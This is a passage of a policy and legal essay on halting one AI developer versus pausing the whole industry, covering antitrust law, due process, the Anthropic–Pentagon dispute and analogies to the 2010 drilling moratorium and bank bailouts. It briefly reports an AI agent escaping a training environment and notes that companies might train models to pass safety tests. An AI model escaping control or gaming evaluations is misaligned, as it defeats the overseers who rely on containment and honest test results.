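Alaga and Schuett considered the voluntary version the easiest to start but also the worst. Under a contract, a company could decide that pausing would cost more than the penalty and pay the penalty instead. They preferred a single auditor for the near future because the tests would be consistent and the companies would not need to deal with one another directly. Ultimately, they wanted a legal requirement because only that would give an elected government a role in the decision.

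The July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, would surely have counted as a failure, and OpenAI did stop work on the prototype involved. Anthropic and Google would then have had to stop work on similar models, but because the prototype was secret, they could not have known which of their models resembled it unless OpenAI revealed how it had built the prototype. An auditor with access to all three companies could have compared the models without passing on any secrets.

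The proposal does not define "similar" or set a threshold for failure. Schuett told Marketplace that the lack of good, reliable tests was probably the main obstacle. Companies might also train their models to pass the tests, though secret test questions would help with this. The released version of a model can also differ from the one testers saw, as happened with GPT-4. An auditor could check for this by comparing digital fingerprints of the tested and released weights.

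Companies could also misuse the trigger. A developer that was falling behind might want a pause to catch up, and one that was ahead might report a false alarm to hold back the others. Alaga and Schuett hoped that whistleblowers would make this too risky. They also thought that the threat of a pause would lead companies to share safety methods, since any one company's failure would stop all of them. That incentive is real, but a general halt also creates a moral hazard, because the company that failed would lose no ground to its rivals.

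### What companies have tried since

OpenAI has paused its own work at least twice. Altman said the July break-in forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios. In September, after another AI agent escaped from a training environment, the company again paused the training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". Its rivals kept releasing new models that autumn.

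Outside testing has gone further. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought only one organization, ARC Evals (now METR), could act as the common auditor. Many companies now share information with METR for a joint report on risk. The September accord at the White House also commits six companies to hiring auditors.

Developers already test their models, give outsiders access to them, and sometimes stop work voluntarily. But no public agreement yet obliges one company to stop when another company's model fails, which coordinated pausing would require.

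### Why competitors cannot simply agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar rule. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to release better models until a certain date, customers would lose products that competition would otherwise have brought them, and the companies could keep charging for their old models. *Coordinated Pausing* warns that US courts may reject public benefit as a defense for an agreement that harms competition. Schuett said in his interview that a contract between developers to pause was "probably just illegal".

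To lower the antitrust risk, each company can announce its own conditions for pausing without discussing them with the others. A common auditor can report a failed test to all of them, so that competitors do not have to talk about their plans. Companies should also avoid setting prices together or punishing those that stay out of the pause.

The wording of OpenAI's proposal therefore matters. Pachocki wrote of common limits that developers would be committed to, which sounds like an agreement. In Kaplan's summary, each company adopts the limits individually, which is legally safer but makes them easier to abandon.

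Existing law offers companies that agree to pause some protection from antitrust claims, though none of it fits well. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but its answer does not stop customers or competitors from suing. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defense and gives the participants a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. Congress designed the act to increase production, so officials would have to explain why an agreement to produce less served the same purpose.

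If AI companies agreed on a pause under the September accord, encouragement from the White House would not by itself protect them from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise gasoline prices by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) asks Congress for "legal certainty" so that developers can work together on safety. Its examples are sharing threat information, testing methods, lessons from incidents and good practice. It does not mention agreeing to pause development. An exemption limited to those examples would protect a company that warned its competitors about a failed test, but not companies that jointly decided how to respond.

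A legally required pause avoids most of this trouble, because companies that obey a government order have not made an agreement with each other. This gave the employees a practical reason to go to Washington, besides the race between their employers.

### Small developers

Any pause needs a lower cut-off so that it doesn't stop university laboratories or companies that adapt existing models. Alaga and Schuett would cover only frontier models. OpenAI's June proposals would likewise limit mandatory testing to the most capable systems and avoid unnecessary barriers for startups.

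A cut-off that exempts some companies from a pause is safe only while those companies stay well below it. If they are a year behind the frontier, they can't reach it during a six-month pause, but they could during a two-year one. The first company to build the dangerous model might then be one that no auditor was watching. A threshold based on capability would catch such a company when it got close, while one based on revenue might never catch it.

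A rule that makes companies reserve computing power for outside customers would most restrict companies without customers. If Safe Superintelligence had to use 70% of its computing power for outside customers, most of its chips would sit idle, while Anthropic could comply by continuing its normal business. Lawmakers might accept this, because a company with a lot of computing power and no customers is doing exactly the work a pause is meant to stop, but they should make that choice deliberately.

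A company could also try to stay under a threshold by dividing its work among several subsidiaries or renting chips from several suppliers. The companies that rent out the chips are well placed to notice this. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests they could write pauses into their terms of service and cut off customers who ignored a pause.

### Published weights

A pause cannot stop anyone with enough hardware from training a model further and removing its safeguards once its weights are public. Alaga and Schuett therefore wanted the companies in their scheme not to publish the weights of frontier models.

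That demand is contentious. In July, supporters of open weights published a letter defending them as part of the open-source software tradition. Anthropic did not sign it. Three days later, it replied that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", as Willison reported, but that it was worried about their use in cyberattacks and biological attacks.

A law could take a middle course and forbid publishing any more open models above the capability limit during the pause. Existing open models would remain available and would still improve as people found better ways to use them, so the gap in capability between them and the models covered by the pause would keep shrinking.

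### Foreign companies

An American pause would bind American companies, and could cover their work in data centers abroad, but it would not bind Chinese companies such as Moonshot or DeepSeek. The US leads by perhaps four to eight months, which limits how long the pause could usefully last. In 2023, *Coordinated Pausing* called the worry about China overblown, partly on the grounds that fear of their own government's reaction gave Chinese companies less reason to build frontier language models. Kimi K3 and its successor have since disproved that part of the argument.

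The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement between the United States and China could provide years of extra time, and possibly decades, compared with about one year from a domestic pause. The international pause would be designed in much the same way, but the checks would have to be far stricter, because a government could build and guard a secret data center, while a company that cheats has to hide it from its own employees. The two countries would also have to agree on auditors they both trusted. The group expects that inspectors would eventually need devices attached to the hardware, for example to monitor traffic between chips, and it wants governments to develop these now. Without them, an emergency agreement might require both countries to switch off most of their AI chips, because neither could tell what the other was using its chips for.

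## Which kind of order is more likely to survive in court?

Under the laws in force in December 2026, an order against one developer is more likely to survive in a US court than an industry-wide pause. Existing statutes give officials some power over particular companies, but none clearly authorizes a pause. If Congress authorized both, the pause would probably be the safer order, because a company that the government singles out can raise constitutional claims that hardly apply to a general rule. Officials would still have to explain why every company must stop. In 2010 a judge blocked a six-month halt on deepwater drilling because the government had not given such an explanation.

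### Judging one company and making a general rule

Two old tax disputes from Colorado still mark the line between a decision about particular people and a general rule.

Denver paved a street and charged the owners of adjoining land for it. Officials set each owner's share by estimating how much the work had benefited that owner's land. The owners could file written complaints but never got a hearing. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court held that they had a right to argue their case and offer evidence, however briefly and informally.

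Colorado later raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40% without hearing from anyone. A property owner sued and lost in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that when a rule affects more than a few people, it is impractical to give each of them a direct voice, and that they are protected instead by their power over the people who make the rules. The paving case was different because officials had judged a small number of owners, each on individual grounds.

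An order halting one AI developer resembles the paving charge, since it depends on facts about one company's model. A pause on all training above a certain size resembles the 40% increase. The comparison is imperfect because a pause might bind only five or six companies, which is barely "more than a few". But in *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973), the Supreme Court focused on whether officials were settling disputed facts about particular parties or setting policy for the future. A pause based on the state of the whole field would therefore probably count as a rule even if it bound only six companies. If officials chose the threshold to catch only one company, a court might well treat the pause as a decision about that company.

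The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, usually requires an agency to publish a draft rule and take comments, though the agency can skip this for "good cause", such as an emergency. The act also lets a court set aside a rule or an order that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which usually means that the agency ignored something important or gave reasons that don't fit the evidence. Congress exempted export controls from most of the act, so if Anthropic had sued over the June order, it would have had to argue that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

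### A hearing before the halt, or after it

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking liberty or property without due process of law. Judges decide how much process a company is due by using the balancing test the Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh what the company stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much additional procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest in acting quickly.

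In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize spoiled poultry from a cold store without hearing the owner first. A closer precedent is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), about a law that required inspectors to shut down a strip mine at once if it put the public in imminent danger. The Court upheld this power, partly because a mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders follow the same pattern, but a developer could wait up to 40 days for a decision. A judge might accept that wait for an unreleased model, but it would be harder to defend for a model that brings in most of a company's revenue.

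National security doesn't remove the government's duty to share unclassified evidence. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to give up its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Officials never showed the company the evidence behind the order. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in 2014 that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic, which gave no reasons, would have been hard to defend under that ruling unless the government could show it had no time to explain.

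Due process is a manageable problem for an order against a single developer, and a general pause mostly avoids it. Officials can halt a single developer first if the danger is immediate, but they must then explain their decision quickly.

### When Congress names the company

The Constitution also bans bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. The ban applies to legislatures, so it would not stop a commerce secretary from halting one developer under a general statute. It would matter if Congress passed a law halting a specific model, such as Claude Fable 5, by name.

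Naming a company makes a law unconstitutional only if the law also punishes the company. To decide whether it does, judges ask whether the burden looks like a traditional punishment, whether it reasonably serves some other purpose, and whether lawmakers meant to punish.

In 2017 Congress barred federal agencies from using any product of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in 2018. The court assumed that the ban on bills of attainder protects companies, but it found that the law was not a punishment, because Congress was trying to keep Russian intelligence out of government computers and Kaspersky could still sell to everyone else. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, lost a similar case in a Texas federal court in 2020 over a law that stopped agencies from buying its equipment and from contracting with companies that relied on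 it.

Both laws controlled how the government spent its own money. A law that stopped one company from training AI models would shut it out of its main business, a far heavier burden. After a leak closed a reactor at the Indian Point nuclear plant in 2000, New York's legislature forbade the plant's owner, Consolidated Edison, to pass the cost of the shutdown on to its customers. A federal appeals court struck down the law in 2002 because it punished the company for past carelessness. Lawmakers angry about an AI accident could easily write a law that fails for the same reason.

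Legislators could avoid passing a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular person or group without trial, by writing a general law and leaving an agency to apply it. It also helps if the company can act to end the halt. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld a law that denied financial aid to students who had not registered for the draft, in part because the students could register at any time and get the aid. A developer that can end a halt by repairing its safeguards is in a similar position.

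A 2024 law also gave TikTok a way to avoid a ban. It named the app and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, and banned the app from the United States unless ByteDance sold it. The D.C. Circuit rejected TikTok's attainder claim, and in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) the Supreme Court unanimously rejected its free speech claim. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied but asked only whether the law served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The government had shown that China could obtain data on some 170 million American users, and Congress did not have to address all data-collecting apps at once.

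That helps a government that wants to halt one developer. It can start with the most dangerous company even if others pose some of the same risk, and even if the product carries speech. But the justices stressed that their ruling was narrow and justified singling out TikTok by its size and a foreign adversary's control over it. An American developer would share only TikTok's size.

### Treating one developer worse than its rivals

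A halted developer might also complain that its rivals were doing the same thing. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of a homeowner's land before connecting her to the water supply, although it had asked her neighbors for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue as a "class of one". People can bring this claim if officials intentionally treated them differently from others in the same situation without a rational reason.

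Anthropic's tests in June, which found the same hacking abilities in rival models, are the sort of evidence a class-of-one claim needs, but the claim would probably still fail. The government could answer that it had started with the most capable model, or with the one that had a known weakness, and a judge needs only one rational reason to uphold the order. The Supreme Court has also since narrowed these claims. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), it rejected them for public employees and remarked that a police officer can ticket one speeding driver and let others go.

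The Administrative Procedure Act offers a better argument where it applies, because an agency that treats similar companies differently has to explain why. Under the FRONTIER Act, a secretary who halted one of three similar models would need to give that explanation in writing.

### Punishment for speaking out: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Officials may not use their powers to punish a company for its speech. A company that alleges retaliation must show that its speech was protected, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the action. The government can still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

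In 2026 two federal courts considered such a claim from Anthropic and reached opposite results. The dispute began when the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Amodei publicly refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems.

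Hegseth relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, so the company had to sue in two courts. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear a challenge under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the designation under the other statute, along with the wider ban, in California.

Rita Lin, the judge in California, blocked that designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, produced after officials had taken two of the three disputed actions. The memorandum said the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

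Lin also compared what officials said with what they did. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had suggested using the Defense Production Act to compel its services, which would have meant declaring it essential to national security. Just after the designation, the department told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin found that the government had retaliated unlawfully. She also ruled that Hegseth had misused the statute and that Anthropic should have had a hearing beforehand, since the government had shown no urgency.

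The D.C. Circuit was more cautious. On April 8 it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on evidence that Claude's built-in limits had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent argument over its use in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and that the company's support for AI regulation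 had nothing to do with it. He also accepted a hearing held after the exclusion instead of before it. The majority considered any error in the timing harmless because Anthropic had since answered the Pentagon's evidence and lost, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The judges disagreed most about the word "manipulate". The 2018 act defines a supply chain risk as the danger that someone will "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority thought that a company could do this openly and with good motives. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being able to enforce its own contract, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision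 Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports. (CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.)

The two rulings can both be right about their statutes, because the law in the California case defines risk more narrowly. They are harder to reconcile on speech. Lin's account of the motive seems more convincing, because a department that feared sabotage would hardly have kept bargaining with the company it suspected. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, which Lin said it was free to do, but it does not explain why agencies with no military role also had to stop using Claude.

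Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in November. Congress may settle part of the argument first. A defense bill under discussion in July would forbid the government to label an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms (*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment*, 2026).

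In both cases the government was acting at least partly as a customer, and judges give it a good deal of freedom in that role. Lin thought the wider ban went so far beyond purchasing that this freedom no longer applied. A halt order has nothing to do with purchasing, so a halted developer could expect at least as much protection as Lin gave Anthropic. The developer could also use officials' public insults as evidence of retaliation. A secretary who had attacked a company in the press would have trouble defending an order against it, even if its model was dangerous. A company would find it much harder to prove that an industry-wide pause was retaliation, because its less outspoken rivals would have to stop too.

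### One blowout and a halt for every driller

The closest American precedent for pausing a whole industry after one company's accident comes from offshore oil. On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers. Oil poured into the Gulf for 87 days.

President Obama ordered a safety review, which the Interior Department published on May 27. The next day Interior Secretary Ken Salazar halted the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. His order stopped work on 33 wells, including those of companies that had no part in the accident. Salazar had clear authority to order a halt, because the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act lets the department suspend offshore operations that threaten serious, irreparable or immediate harm to life, property or the environment.

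Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply ships for the rigs, sued with other service companies. In *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on June 22, finding that Salazar had probably acted arbitrarily. The safety review described one accident and recommended many new precautions, but it did not show that the other rigs posed the same threat. It did not explain how long the precautions would take, so it did not support a six-month moratorium. Salazar had defined deep water as anything over 500 feet, but the review never mentioned that figure and discussed the difficulties of drilling below 1,000 feet.

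The review's summary also implied that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium. Eight of those engineers said publicly that they disagreed with a blanket halt. The department's inspector general later traced the false impression to late editing at the White House.

If rigs share the same kind of safety equipment and it has just failed on one of them, halting the others may be sensible. US regulators grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes because the planes shared a design. This weakens the comparison Feldman drew when he asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" But Salazar did not argue in his order that the rigs shared this kind of risk.

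His second attempt came closer. On July 8 an appeals court refused to suspend Feldman's ruling, and four days later Salazar replaced the first moratorium with one set to last until November 30. He dropped the 500-foot line and defined the halt by the type of rig and blowout preventer, the set of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. He also gave fuller reasons: drilling needed new safety rules, the industry had no proven way to contain a blowout in deep water, and the ships and equipment for cleaning up a spill were in use at Macondo, so a second spill would have met almost no response. This last reason applied to the most careful driller as much as to BP.

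The new order stopped nearly the same rigs as the old one. Feldman doubted that it was different, but Salazar lifted it on October 12, before any court had decided whether it was lawful. Feldman later held the department in contempt for defying his injunction. An appeals court reversed the contempt ruling in 2012 because the injunction had covered only the first moratorium.

The government lost in court but still got most of the halt it wanted, because companies expected another order and largely left their rigs idle until it came. AI developers might behave differently. If a judge blocked a pause for three weeks, a company that had saved its partly trained model could resume training within hours and finish before officials had written a better order.

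The ruling might also free only some of the companies. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not issue injunctions that protect people who have not sued. Judges can probably still set aside an unlawful agency rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. But if the president ordered a pause directly, without an agency rule, and one developer won an injunction against it, that developer might be the only one allowed to continue.

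#### What the moratorium cost

The Interior Department estimated in July 2010 that the second moratorium could eliminate more than 23,000 jobs. By September, a federal study had lowered the estimate to between 8,000 and 12,000 temporary job losses, because companies had kept most of their crews and used the time for maintenance.

The economist Joseph Aldy, who had worked on energy policy in the Obama White House, compared employment and wages along the Gulf Coast before and after the BP oil spill and the drilling moratorium. He found in 2014 that the Louisiana parishes most dependent on oil had gained jobs on balance. His method measured the combined effect of the spill, the cleanup and the moratorium, and BP hired many people for the cleanup, so the result doesn't prove that the moratorium was harmless. But the early forecasts of disaster were badly wrong, which is a reason for caution when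 AI companies tell a judge what a pause would cost them.

Companies might also ask for compensation. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that building moratoria lasting 32 months around Lake Tahoe did not automatically count as taking the owners' property, and that judges should weigh the circumstances of each case. The government would probably not have to pay companies for an AI pause of a few months.

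### Does any existing law authorize a pause?

Salazar could cite a statute about suspending offshore drilling. A president who wanted to pause AI development would have no statute that direct, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected emergency measures that lacked clear support from Congress.

In 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which judges still follow, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action and weakest when he acts against its will. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize factories. It has not rejected an AI pause, so a president could argue that the question is open. If Congress passed the FRONTIER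 Act with its July exclusivity clause, an emergency pause would fall into the category where Jackson considered presidential power weakest.

An old statute with broad wording may not be enough either. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention halted evictions across much of the country under a 1944 disease-control law. The Supreme Court ended the moratorium in 2021, saying that Congress must speak clearly when it gives an agency powers of vast economic and political significance, a rule lawyers call the major questions doctrine.

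In February 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs, although the act lets the president "regulate" imports in a national emergency. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three thought the statute's ordinary meaning was enough. Pausing the country's most valuable new industry would surely count as a major question.

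Several existing laws might support part of a pause.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act supports a ban more naturally than a tariff, because it expressly allows the president to "prohibit" transactions. But the threat must come largely from abroad, and the transactions must involve a foreign interest. The president might use the act to stop foreign customers from renting American chips. It clearly doesn't cover an American company that trains a model on its own chips with American staff.

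The Defense Production Act lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defense. In 2020 the government used this power to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country. It could try to allocate computing power in the same way, for example by reserving it for defense work or for running existing models, which would leave less for training. This is probably the best available argument. However, the act restricts government control of the civilian market, and its purpose is to increase production. Leaving chips idle fits that purpose no better than a voluntary agreement to pause would.

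**Export-control law** could support the kind of published control that Mayer Brown suggested, and the Commerce Department could issue it without first taking public comments. The control could limit foreign access, but it would not stop an American company from training a model in the United States with staff who are citizens or permanent residents.

**The Communications Act** lets the president close communications facilities during a war or a threat of war. Congress wrote the provision for radio stations and telephone lines. It might allow him to cut off access to a model over the internet, but it is unlikely to let him stop training inside a data center.

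Officials have more legal tools against a single company than against the whole industry. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in a 2021 settlement it made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models built from users' pictures. The government can also refuse to buy from a company, restrict its exports, or ban a foreign adversary's products, as the Commerce Department did with Kaspersky's software in 2024. None of these is a general power to halt an American developer's training, and using one that way would invite the same objection as a pause. But they do allow the government to start with an existing statute and an actual violation.

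### What officials would need to put in writing

Suppose, as before, that tests show company A's unreleased model can shut down power stations without human help, and officials suspect that companies B and C have similar models. Suppose also that Congress has passed a law allowing either kind of order.

To halt company A, the secretary should rely on test results for A's own model and explain how they meet the legal standard. The secretary should also record why a smaller step, such as keeping the model off outside networks, would not be enough. Company A should get the unclassified evidence at once and a hearing within days, and the order should state what repair would end it. If officials have tested company B's model and decided not to halt it, they should record how the two cases differ. Officials should leave out everything that A's executives have said about the government. In the Pentagon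 case, a memorandum about the company's conduct in the press became the best evidence against the department that wrote it.

To pause all three companies, officials would need evidence of a shared danger, but they would not have to prove that any of the companies had done something wrong. Test results from B and C would be the most persuasive, but a shared training method known to produce the ability might be enough. A finding that power companies could not yet survive such an attack, no matter whose model carried it out, might also be enough. It would serve the same purpose as Salazar's point about the cleanup ships.

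Every number in the order would need a source. If the pause covered models above 10²⁶ operations, officials would have to explain in the record why smaller models were safe enough to leave out. They should also consider stopping only the models that fail a test, and give their reasons if they reject that option. Any outside experts should see the final text before the government claims their support. The length of the pause should be based on the time needed for a particular job. For example, it could last the four months that power companies say they need to repair their control systems.

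## Who gains and who loses under each kind of order?

An order against one AI developer helps its rivals, which can win its customers and catch up while the developer is halted. An industry-wide pause protects whichever company is ahead when it starts, and it helps companies the rule doesn't reach because they are too small or based abroad. A careful developer can lose under either kind of order, since officials who dislike it might single it out, and a pause would stop it because of another developer's accident.

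### Favors and burdens

The Dodd-Frank limit on emergency lending stops officials from favoring one company. The reasons for that limit may not apply to a halt order, which imposes a burden.

Moral hazard is the main reason not to rescue a single company, but it does not apply to halting one. Expecting a rescue can make a company reckless, whereas expecting a halt for recklessness gives it reason to be careful. Rescues also tend to help the wrong firms. Clark, Kabaker and Sachs (2018), who helped run the bank rescue, acknowledged in *Bank Capital, Phase 2* that the firms most in need of help were usually the ones that had bought the most bad loans: "It is the most culpable that become the most vulnerable." Halting the developer whose model escaped puts the burden on the company responsible.

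Halting one developer at least puts the losses on the company at fault, but shareholders and customers lose money while the executive who skipped a safety test may keep the job. Clark and colleagues raised a similar objection to the argument that winding down big banks would punish them, because the losses would fall on the banks' lenders and not on the executives.

The worry about favoritism still applies, because halting one company helps its competitors, who can take its customers, hire its staff and rent its chips. An official who wanted to help a friendly developer could do so without lending it money, by halting the company ahead of it.

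An order that burdens a company has a safeguard that a favor lacks, because the company has a strong reason to challenge it in court. A company that gets a rescue loan won't complain, and the taxpayers and competitors who bear the cost may each lose too little to sue. A halted developer loses a great deal and can afford good lawyers. But it may prefer to bargain, and a government that can halt a company can also extract concessions from it. Anthropic never sued over the June order. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30. By then the company had made commitments that no statute required.

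### What rescue money did to competition

The 2008 bank rescue gives some idea of how much a selective government action can affect a market. Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) that October, and over the next year or so the Treasury used it to invest $204.9 billion in 709 banking organizations.

Berger and Roman (2013), in *Did TARP banks get competitive advantages?*, compared banks that received TARP funds with other US commercial banks from 2005 to 2012. After the program began, the recipients' share of local banking assets rose by about 0.45 percentage points more than other banks' did, a gain of 9% on the average share of 4.9%. Their market power rose by about 75% relative to other banks, as measured by the Lerner index, the share of a price that exceeds the cost of supplying one more unit. The index averaged about 5%, and the program added almost four percentage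 points.

Depositors and lenders apparently saw the recipients as safer and accepted lower interest from them. Banks that repaid the government early gained most or all of the advantage. They escaped the program's dividends and pay limits but kept the reputation for safety.

Officials preferred healthier applicants, which might have grown anyway, so Berger and Roman matched recipients with similar banks that got nothing. They also used political connections, such as having headquarters in the district of a congressman on a relevant subcommittee, to predict which banks would get the money. Banks that repaid early still showed an advantage in both tests. The second test works only if connections helped banks get the money, which suggests the program wasn't neutral even though almost any sound bank could apply.

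*Did TARP Distort Competition Among Sound Banks?* found less distortion, but it studied banks that received no money. Those more likely to be rescued in the future charged more for loans and paid depositors a smaller premium for risk. But their loans and deposits grew no faster, and their wider profit margins disappeared after 2010. Expecting help seems to have raised profits for a while without leading customers to switch banks, whereas receiving it did lead some to switch.

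The percentages mean little for AI, but the mechanism may matter more. An official act changed what customers believed about a company, and the effect outlasted the act. A halt could have a lasting effect in the opposite direction if buyers came to avoid a developer whose models the government might switch off again. Anthropic kept most of its customers in June, so one short halt evidently isn't enough to cause this. Depositors also worry about losing their savings, while a business that buys access to an AI model can keep a second supplier ready.

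### Do favored companies make their rivals reckless?

Economists have usually studied whether a government guarantee makes the protected bank take more risk. *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies* (Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel, 2010) examines how the guarantee affects that bank's competitors. A protected bank can borrow cheaply, so it can offer depositors more or charge borrowers less, which reduces its competitors' profits. With poorer prospects, those competitors have less to lose by failing and may take more risk.

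To test this, they used credit ratings to estimate the chance of a government rescue for each of more than 5,000 banks in 30 countries in 2003. For each bank, they then added up its competitors' shares of national banking assets, each multiplied by that competitor's chance of rescue. A competitor with 20% of the assets and a 50% chance of rescue would add 10 percentage points to the total.

An increase of 10 points went with a rise of 0.56 percentage points in a bank's problem loans as a share of its assets, or about a fifth of the 2.82% average. Allowing for differences between types of bank, such as savings banks and cooperatives, reduced the rise to about 0.42 points. Except at government-owned banks, a bank's own protection did not make it riskier, perhaps because a protected bank has valuable profits to preserve.

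This evidence covers only one year, and countries with many protected banks may differ in other ways that the controls missed. Selective help can make the whole system safer even while it distorts competition. *Do Bank Bailouts Reduce or Increase Systemic Risk?* (Berger, Roman and Sedunov, 2017) found that TARP money reduced the danger its recipients posed to the financial system, mainly by giving them more capital to absorb losses.

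A halted AI developer resembles the unprotected bank because it returns with fewer customers and stronger rivals, so it has less to protect and more reason to take risks. Its rivals, with more business to lose, might become more careful. I would not rely on rivals becoming more careful, because that assumes companies avoid risk to protect their existing profits. A developer that expects an enormous prize for building the first superhuman system may take risks however well its current business is doing. The banks were also responding to guarantees that lasted for years, while a halt might last weeks.

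### What banks paid to avoid attention

A bank that needs cash overnight can borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, but many are reluctant to because anyone who finds out may conclude that the bank is in trouble. In December 2007 the Federal Reserve created the Term Auction Facility to get around this stigma. Banks bid for loans as a group and received the money three days later, so taking part did not suggest desperation. A fully subscribed auction had at least ten winners because no bank could take more than a tenth of the money on offer.

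The auctions let economists measure how much banks would pay to avoid the stigma. Every winner paid the lowest accepted bid, and could also borrow from the discount window on terms at least as good. A bank that cared only about cost would therefore never bid above the discount window's rate, because it could still borrow from the window if a lower bid lost.

In *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2011) found that more than half of the bidders in the Federal Reserve's loan auctions bid above the discount window rate. About half of those did so in at least two-thirds of the auctions they entered, so the bids were unlikely to be mistakes. Across the auctions and two other sources of funding, banks were willing to pay an average of 0.44 percentage points extra to avoid the window, or $4.4 million a year on a $1 billion loan. The premium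 rose to 1.26 points after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

The stigma of borrowing from the discount window has proved hard to remove. In March 2020 the eight largest US banks announced that they had borrowed from it, hoping to make it respectable. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024), in *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*, still found banks, especially small ones, paying extra to borrow elsewhere in the following years. Banks that paid extra were more than three times as likely to fail as those that did not, while banks that used the window were less likely to fail than a typical bank. The market was therefore wrong to read window borrowing as a sign of weakness, and the banks most anxious to avoid attention were often the ones that needed it.

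### Who would report a dangerous model?

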